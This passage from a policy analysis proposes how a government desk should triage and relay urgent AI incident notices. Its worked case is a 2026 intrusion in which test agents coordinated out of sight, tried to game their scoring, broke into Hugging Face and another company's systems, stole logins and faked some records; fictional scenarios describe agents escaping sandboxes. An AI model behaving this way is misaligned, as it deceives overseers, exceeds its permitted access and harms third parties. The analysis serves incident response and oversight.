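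Their criteria therefore escalate three kinds of incident before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. The precedent is a World Health Organization rule that countries must report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few people are ill. This is a good design for an urgent desk because the caller only has to recognise the event, not predict its consequences.

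The desk can compare notices from different callers, which no single caller can do. Three developers might each report a minor intrusion from the same address, and reports that look unimportant alone could together reveal one large attack. Gomez and colleagues point out that European rules for banks already require firms to combine computer failures that share a cause. CISA's revised cyber incident form now uses terms from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can match reports from different organisations (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

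*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) assigns all triage to the receiving side. A coordinator would sort reports by severity and send them to groups with prepared plans for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access. The groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they received, and company staff who took part would have to recuse themselves from some cases. This independence is useful because a developer has an incentive to understate the severity of its own incident.

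An urgent desk needs fixed categories to determine when a developer has to call, and a watch officer to decide how urgent the notice is. The officer should be free to raise the urgency alone but need a second opinion to lower it below the level the caller requested.

An urgent desk should first ask whether someone can still prevent harm. In one of the ten cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The case failed the criteria because AI had not caused the attack. That test may be reasonable for deciding whether countries need to coordinate, but police could have used a warning whatever the cause.

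California now has to decide how to triage information about AI incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services.

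The office could start by asking on its web portal whether the harm is continuing and whether anyone outside the company needs to act. If both answers are yes, it could page an officer.

### Severity scales

Severity is how bad an incident is, while urgency depends on how much a quick response would help. A disaster that is already over can be severe without being urgent. An intruder who has reached one unimportant server may have done little harm so far, but a call in the next ten minutes could prevent much greater harm.

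Most published scales measure severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm, including physical injury and financial loss. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) showed that a language model can do this scoring, using a trial tool that rated reports in a public database. Such scores help researchers find trends, but the first person to report an incident seldom knows how much harm it will eventually cause.

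Scales also work poorly for harm spread across many people or categories. Gomez and colleagues looked at sexualised deepfakes that users made with the image generator Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. When the researchers applied numerical definitions, the case scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. They escalated it anyway after assessing the images as a group. The result seems right, but it depended more on judgement than on the scale.

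A scale is more useful to a watch officer if each level specifies an action. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level American military standard in this way. At the worst level, L1, staff stop automated processing and escalate immediately. At L2, a person must review the results before anyone relies on them. At L3, periodic checks are enough, and at L4, the system handles the failure automatically or leaves it for later.

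Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out three classes of response to catastrophic cases. Class 0 includes automatic off-switches and isolating particular systems. Class 1 extends to dividing up national computer networks, and Class 2 to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades the loss of control itself as deviation, bounded or strict.

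These scales do not all run in the same direction. Level 1 is the mildest on MIT's scale and the worst on the military one, while Class 1 falls in the middle of Gruetzemacher's. A caller who reports "a level one incident" could mean anything from the mildest kind to the worst, so an urgent desk should describe severity in plain words instead of numbers.

The US government has no common severity scale for AI incidents yet, though NIST, NSA and CISA suggest that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and published its findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's bulletin announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas for future work that include evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities, but it does not mention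 severity.

NIST's slides for the workshop divide the work into attacks on AI systems and incidents of misuse or malfunction. The distinction helps people who write guidance, but a first caller often can't tell which of the two they are reporting, and the victim needs the same warning in both cases.

### A script for the first call

A first call should include only questions whose answers affect what the officer does next. Healey argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) that governments should work out which decisions a report will inform before they set its deadline and contents. Federal agencies have not done this consistently. They use 13 forms and 10 websites for cyber incidents, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form.

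Six questions would be enough for an AI desk:

| Question | What the officer does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Is it still happening? | Sets the urgency |
| Have you stopped the agent, and how do you know? | Keeps the caller on the line and brings in a specialist if the agent may still be running |
| Could copies of the model or agent, or stolen passwords, still be in use? | Treats the harm as continuing if they could |
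| Who outside your company is affected? | Works out whom to warn, from a server address if the caller has no name |
| What evidence are you keeping? | Asks the caller to save logs and switch off automatic deletion |
| Whom can we call back, and on what number? | Checks the caller's identity and arranges the next call |

"I don't know" is an acceptable answer to all of the questions except the last. If the caller doesn't know whether the agent has stopped, the officer should assume it is still running.

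The evidence question is included because a developer could report on time and still lose the records that would show which systems its agent had entered. State AI laws require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep, according to LaRoche (2026) in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. The officer need not see the evidence that night, but someone at the company has to preserve the logs.

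The six questions should take about three minutes. Pogorelec reports that CISA's form takes an estimated 30 minutes, including the time needed to gather information. That is reasonable for a report that analysts will study later, but too long while an agent is still moving through a network. CISA gives each report an incident number, which the sender can use to attach malicious code afterwards. This is worth copying, since an AI desk could take the short call first and add everything else under the same number.

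A common format for the later report may come from ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard on the data that AI incident reports should contain. NIST's slides on the project list existing forms studied for it, including those for faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products. But a standard that covered every kind of AI failure would probably require too much information for a first call.

### Four tiers and three notices

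The tier depends on whether harm is continuing and whether anyone outside the company must act, both facts from the script. Harm counts as continuing if it could start again before morning.

| | Harm is continuing | Harm has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders must act | **Immediate:** warn them within 15 minutes | **Same day:** warn them before the day ends |
| The developer can deal with it alone | **Watch:** call the developer back every hour | **Record:** ask for a written report |

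The false tip to the Philadelphia police would have been a same-day notice, because it was doing no further harm but only the police could remove it from their records. An agent misbehaving inside its developer's network would be on watch, and would move to the immediate tier if it got out. The tier also affects which responders the officer contacts.

The following three notices are fictional.

**Stolen weights.** At 02:10 on a Saturday, a security engineer reports that someone has copied a model's weights to a rented server. The notice is immediate even though the transfer ended 40 minutes ago, because the answer to the question about copies is yes and the company that owns the server could freeze it before the thieves move the file.

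The engineer says the transfer could have been a badly configured backup, and puts the chance of theft at 30%. If calling the server company costs $20,000 in staff time and disruption, and a quick freeze would avert an average of $2 million of harm if the weights were stolen, the call is worth making when the chance of theft is above 1%. The officer should therefore call without waiting for the engineer to be sure. If the thieves had already published the weights, a call at night would achieve much less, and the notice could wait until later that day.

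**An agent in another company's network.** At 14:20, a developer reports that an agent it was testing has entered another company's network. The developer ended the run at 14:05. When the officer asks how the developer knows the agent has stopped, one of its engineers checks and finds that the agent had created an account on the company's server and started a program there. Only the company that owns the server can stop that program, so this notice is immediate too.

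The emergency is almost certainly real, but the officer may not know whom to call. The engineer has only a server address, which belongs to a cloud provider. The officer should call the provider's emergency contact, give the address and the times, and ask it to warn the customer.

Suppose that at 03:40 an automatic control stops an agent that is trying to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts an engineer. Nothing got out, and the agent obtained no passwords. The notice of this near-miss goes into the record tier, and nobody else needs to be woken.

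The officer should still ask how the agent nearly escaped. If it used a flaw in software that other developers also run, those developers need to fix it, and the notice moves up to same day. Gomez and colleagues include a similar test of whether a near-miss has revealed a weakness that affects other systems.

One real case from Gomez and colleagues would rank higher on these tiers than on their own scale. Security researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in. Gomez and colleagues classed the case as an alert because little harm had occurred. But others could have found the opening and taken the tokens. Until the platform secured the database and cancelled the tokens, an urgent desk should have treated the notice as immediate.

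### Hoaxes and callbacks

A false notice could do damage. A rival, a prankster or an extortionist might call to say that an AI agent was inside a hospital's computers, hoping the hospital would disconnect them. The caller might also be software, and a familiar voice proves little about who is calling, because software can imitate voices.

The simplest protection against hoaxes is to call back. Each developer would register its night contacts and their numbers in advance, and the officer would call the registered number instead of the one the caller gave. Officers should also find the victim's number independently, so that a hoaxer can't pose as both the developer and the hospital.

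The desk should still listen to victims and worried employees, who won't be on the list. A notice from an unknown caller is less likely to be real, but the probability may still be perhaps 5%. That is high enough to justify asking a company to check its logs, but not disconnecting a hospital. The officer can therefore pass on a warning, marked as unverified, while trying to confirm it.

The most drastic responses need the strongest confirmation. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is plausible for an automatic off-switch, which is easy to reset, but much less convincing for shutting down a power grid. If the feared loss is large enough, the alert rule would justify a shutdown at almost any probability. A skilled hoaxer could exploit that, so no single call should be able to trigger such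 a drastic step.

### Retraction without penalty

A company applies its own version of the alert rule before it calls. Suppose a notice would cost it $1 million in legal trouble and bad publicity, and an early warning would save it $5 million in later claims. It would call only if it thought the chance of a real emergency was above 20%, whereas the desk would want a call at 0.2%. When the chance is between those two figures, the company stays silent even though the public would benefit from a call.

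Being able to retract a notice narrows this gap. If a mistaken notice cost the company only $50,000, it would call at 1%. Nuclear plants can already retract notices. The EU's code of practice offers some related protection, since reporting a serious incident under it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

An AI desk should penalise callers only for notices they knew to be false. When a caller retracts a notice, the desk should keep the original and the reason for the retraction, and tell everyone it had alerted. If one developer retracts far more notices than the others, the desk can help it improve its checks. A developer that never retracts anything may be waiting too long to call.

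Retractions need the same identity checks as notices. An intruder with access to a developer's e-mail, or an AI agent that had got into its network, could falsely retract a genuine report. The officer should call the registered number and speak to a person before telling responders to stand down.

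## Direct links to those who can act

After a watch officer sorts a notice, someone has to act on it. A direct link to a responder consists of a named duty officer, a channel that works at night, authority to act and regular tests, because a telephone number alone does not ensure that anyone will act.

Suppose an AI agent is inside a regional hospital's network at 02:00 on a Sunday. If the hospital has no duty officer for computer emergencies, the switchboard takes a message for the IT department, which reads it on Monday. If it has a duty officer but lists only an office number, nobody answers. If a technician answers but isn't allowed to disconnect a server, the agent carries on while the technician tries to wake a director. And if nobody has tested the contact details, the director may have changed phones months ago, a fault as easy to miss as the dead line to the Pentagon.

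### Who could act on which hazard

The right responder depends on the hazard. The table covers the United States.

| Hazard | Who could act | What they could do in the first hours | What only the developer can do | Legal power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in another company's network | The victim, its cloud provider, CISA, the FBI | Cut the agent's access, suspend rented servers, warn other victims | End every run and list the systems the agent reached | A court can let police seize or clean particular computers |
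| Stolen model weights | The company storing the copy, the FBI | Freeze the account and trace the thieves | Confirm that the file is genuine and what the model can do | A court can order the seizure of a known copy |
| Help with a biological weapon | The FBI, suppliers of biological materials, health authorities | Find the user, hold deliveries, prepare treatment | Identify and block the account, save the conversations | Police can arrest the user and search for materials |
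| Fraudulent forms or payments | The recipient, the bank | Reject the form or hold the payment | List everything the agent sent | A court can forbid further fraud |
| Dangerous physical actions | The site's operator, emergency services | Switch off the machine and move people away | Disconnect the agent from all similar machines | Safety regulators can ground or recall some machines |

The victim of an intrusion can usually respond fastest, because it can cut its own connections without asking anyone. The cloud provider can help when a developer has found a server but does not know who rents it. If an agent is controlling a machine, someone beside the off-switch can do more than anyone on the telephone, and the desk is more useful for warning other sites that run the same machine.

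A biological threat usually develops more slowly, since the user still has to obtain materials and make them work. Identifying the user matters more than saving a few hours, and may depend on the developer's account records. The watch officer should pass on as little technical detail as possible, because the same instructions could help someone else.

### Powers to order a stop

Most developers will want to stop an agent that has broken into another company. An order to stop it matters if the developer refuses, disputes the danger or cannot be reached.

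The table lists no general power to make a developer stop running a model. But courts can approve action against particular computers, as in April 2021, when one allowed the FBI to remove hackers' code from hundreds of American e-mail servers without first getting each owner's consent. This was a clean-up rather than an emergency stop, because the hackers had broken in weeks earlier.

State officials can threaten to go to court. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter asking it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it showed that it could do so responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also told it to preserve its records. The request to stop was not legally binding, and a state would have needed a court order to enforce it.

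A bill in the House of Representatives would go further by authorising the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 23 July 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the bill had passed, and like the other AI bills before this Congress, it could lapse in January.

Such a power would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because officials would not have known whose model to shut down. A power to delay a restart might have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of its internal services, and it resumed its hacking tests two days later. An official with that power might have asked for better evidence that the agents were contained, but would first have had to learn of the problem, which was still internal to OpenAI.

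The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model may not apply to one that was never on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Even a willing developer can find it hard to stop a model completely. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff began to shut down the tests after an alarm on 19 July. By 23 July they believed they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but they then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. A legal order to stop would need to cover every copy and version, and someone would have to check that the developer had found them all.

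### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, then attacked Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The report dated the start of the main message board to 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July.

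OpenAI's detection and response were outside the scope of their work, so the table relies on the two companies for who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alarm sounds, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5 July | A second alarm leads staff to a serious internal breach | OpenAI, and the software's supplier the next day |
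| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion but not its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company sees the connection |
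| 19 July | A third alarm sounds at OpenAI | OpenAI, which does not yet link it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible nine days after the intrusion began, or roughly ten according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, and software that uses language models to sort security alerts detected them.

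Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reported that the FBI heard from the victim before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It is less clear when OpenAI told the American government. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no date. On 2 September Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's reply to members of Congress named no agency it had informed.

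*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, proposed that Congress ask whether OpenAI had rules on when to tell leaders, affected parties and the government, and whether staff had followed them. Without answers, outsiders can't tell whether the company lacked a procedure or failed to use one.

### Where a desk could have changed the outcome

The earliest opportunity to warn Hugging Face was in May, when some agents used logins that its users had accidentally made public and created material on its platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But if someone had recognised what the agents were doing and warned Hugging Face, it would have had more than six weeks before the intrusion to cancel those logins and look for other exposed ones.

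A government desk could not have made that happen, because the information did not reach the right people inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May. The leaders handling the 5 July alarm did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. With that knowledge, they might have treated the breach as a continuing problem instead of repairing the service and carrying on.

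The alarms of 27 June and 5 July are weaker cases for a desk. The known harm was still inside OpenAI, so the company would probably have had a routine call at most. A watch officer might usefully have asked how staff knew the agents had stopped, but could not have investigated OpenAI's network.

A desk would have been most useful after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A watch officer who had received that name earlier could have called OpenAI's night contact directly instead of calling every developer. If the officer had made the connection on 14 July, OpenAI would have known six days sooner.

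Gaining those six days would not have prevented the break-in, and Hugging Face shut the intruders out without OpenAI's help. But agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. An earlier connection might have prevented that. It would also have let OpenAI find sooner the outside accounts where its agents had stored stolen logins.

The desk could also have helped Hugging Face investigate. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. A watch officer could have verified Hugging Face's identity and asked a provider to lift the block. Hugging Face might still have preferred to use its own computers, because that kept the attack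 data and stolen logins in-house.

By the evening of 20 July, a desk could have done little to speed things up. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the third alarm. The more serious failure was that OpenAI had missed the attack while it was happening, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) criticised when they requested a briefing on 31 July.

OpenAI has since changed how its staff must respond to severe alarms. Its monitors now page people at any hour, aiming to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June staff let the test run when the danger was unclear. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end tests automatically if nobody answers.

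OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring while companies train and test models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could burden competitors with fewer resources. The proposal would still address the part of the failure that a desk could not.

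### Telling the victims

In an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) writes that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some merit. Townsend (2026) noted in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the guidance is voluntary. Developers can therefore ignore it, and it gives victims no right to a warning.

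The reporting channels it recommends for affected parties help only a victim who knows which developer's agent is responsible. Hugging Face did not know, so it would have had to contact each developer in turn.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that developers have no similar duty to tell the public when a model escapes. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may therefore have to explain the breach to its users while the developer can stay publicly silent.

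In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that many incidents, including ones like this, may not need very fast reports. They want companies to be free to focus on limiting the damage, and suggest that a simple notice could come first if a full report would get in the way. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar advice. Both suit a regulator better than a victim, who needs to know quickly because a stolen password works until somebody cancels it.

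OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face on 20 July after finding its logins among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins. If it had not, the warning would have been urgent even if OpenAI had not finished tracing the intrusion. A first warning should therefore include the affected logins and the times of suspicious activity, so that the victim can check its records.

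Arnold and Llerena also warn that reports do little good if they stay with a state agency that has limited authority. Likewise, if the law requires urgent notices to go to a recipient who cannot contact victims or order anyone to act, that recipient needs a standing arrangement with someone who can.

### Who would coordinate the response

For oil spills, officials name an On-Scene Coordinator in advance to direct the response. AI incidents have no obvious equivalent. The White House's Super Intelligence Force can press companies to report, but nothing public suggests that it has staff to manage an intrusion at night.

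The Justice Department created its own AI task force in November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and serves as the department's main link to the White House group, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). It could help if model weights were stolen or a user were planning an attack. But it would be a poor first contact for a developer reporting its own accident, because the developer's lawyers would want to review the report before anyone called a prosecutor.

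A better starting point is a 2016 presidential directive on major cyber attacks. It gave the FBI the lead in pursuing the attackers and the Department of Homeland Security, where CISA now does this work, the lead in helping the victims. An AI desk could divide cases the same way. CISA would name the coordinator when an AI agent was in someone's network, and the FBI would name one when model weights were stolen or an AI helped someone with a weapon. A false form or payment would rarely need a coordinator, since the recipient could reject it.

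Some events would fall under both CISA and the FBI. Hugging Face needed help with its network while the FBI looked for a suspected criminal, and the source turned out to be a test. The watch officer should have a rule for these cases, such as giving CISA the lead until the harm stops. If each agency thinks the other is in charge, the delay could be longer than if the wrong agency took the lead.

The coordinator would need the authority to ask any major developer to search its records at once, and money to hire specialists. On-Scene Coordinators can pay for a clean-up from a federal fund, and the government can then recover the cost from the polluter. A similar fund would matter most when the victim is a small organisation. Hugging Face could run a large AI model on its own computers and had outside specialists to help, but a town council might have neither if an agent entered its payroll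 system.

The coordinator should make sure that the victim and the developer each have what they need from the other. It should not run the victim's computers or the developer's tests, because the people who built those systems know what will break if someone switches them off.

### Links across borders

An agent running in the United States can break into a computer in Australia, so the two countries' desks need a way to reach each other at night. Two existing networks show different ways to do this.

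The Soviet government made no public announcement of the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 for more than two days, by which time workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident on a country's territory may send a significant amount of radioactive material across other countries' borders, it must notify them "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country must also have a contact point that is continuously available.

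The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, in Vienna, acts as the hub. Trained officers are on call outside office hours. They pass on notices, ask governments for missing facts and arrange help from teams that countries have registered in advance. The centre cannot order a country to shut down a reactor, but it can ask questions before a notice arrives. In March 2011, for example, it contacted Japan after hearing of the earthquake from the agency's seismic safety centre.

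An AI hub on this model would have to deal with companies as well as governments. A developer might call the American desk, which would call the hub. The hub would then call the Australian desk, which would call the victim. At 15 minutes per call, the warning would reach the victim after an hour. That is slow for an active intrusion, but much faster than the month OpenAI took to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare statistics portal.

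The other network connects countries directly. Article 35 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, requires every member to have a contact point available day and night. The contact point gives immediate help with investigations, which includes giving technical advice, preserving data and finding suspects. The United States and Australia are members.

The convention lets police in one country ask another to preserve data quickly, before they make a formal request to obtain it. The data must then be kept for at least 60 days, which gives lawyers time to prepare that request. If an agent had copied itself to a rented server abroad, an AI coordinator could similarly ask for the server's contents to be copied and kept that night, leaving disputes about access until later.

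But the network exists for criminal cases. The convention's offence of illegal access requires intent, so an agent that acted without instructions raises the same problem as it does under American hacking law. Police can still ask for help while they think a human hacker may be responsible, as the FBI could have done after Hugging Face called. Their legal basis might weaken once they learned that the intrusion came from a test. The network also could not reach every server an agent might use, because China and Russia are not members.

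An agreement on AI incidents could combine the two designs. Each country would name a desk that any other country could call directly about an active intrusion. A small hub would keep the list of numbers, test them and pass on warnings that concerned many countries. The agreement should apply to harm from an AI agent whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

### What drills should measure

A drill should measure how long it takes to stop the harm, including when a person answered, when someone entitled to act made a decision, and when the agent lost its access. These times are more useful than the attendance and participant feedback that organisers often record, because participants can find a drill useful even if they failed to reach anyone with authority.

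Frequent tests let staff find and repair broken links before an emergency. Suppose a contact number stops working at random about once every three years, and staff repair it as soon as a test finds the fault. With weekly tests, the number is out of order 0.3% of the time. With yearly tests, it is out of order about 15% of the time, so roughly one emergency call in seven would fail.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a company will answer reliably. If it answers all 20 of 20 surprise calls, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that it fails less than 5% of the time, it would have to answer 59 in a row, which would take more than a year at one call a week. A desk should therefore keep its tests unannounced and short enough to repeat often.

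The IAEA runs exercises of different sizes for this reason. The simplest ones test whether contact points respond, while the largest simulate a severe accident and take place every three to five years. One of these, in June 2025, simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant over two days. Besides its weekly practice calls, an AI network could hold one full exercise a year with victims, cloud providers and foreign desks.

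The full exercise should include failures, such as a first duty officer who is on a flight, a server address that belongs to a company that has changed its name, or developer records that are false. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully faked at least one entry. The fakes they saw were small tests, but staff should practise checking an agent's record against another source before telling a victim that the danger is over.

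Organisers should also hide a second copy of the agent in the drill. The developer fails if it stops the first copy and reports success while the second is still running.
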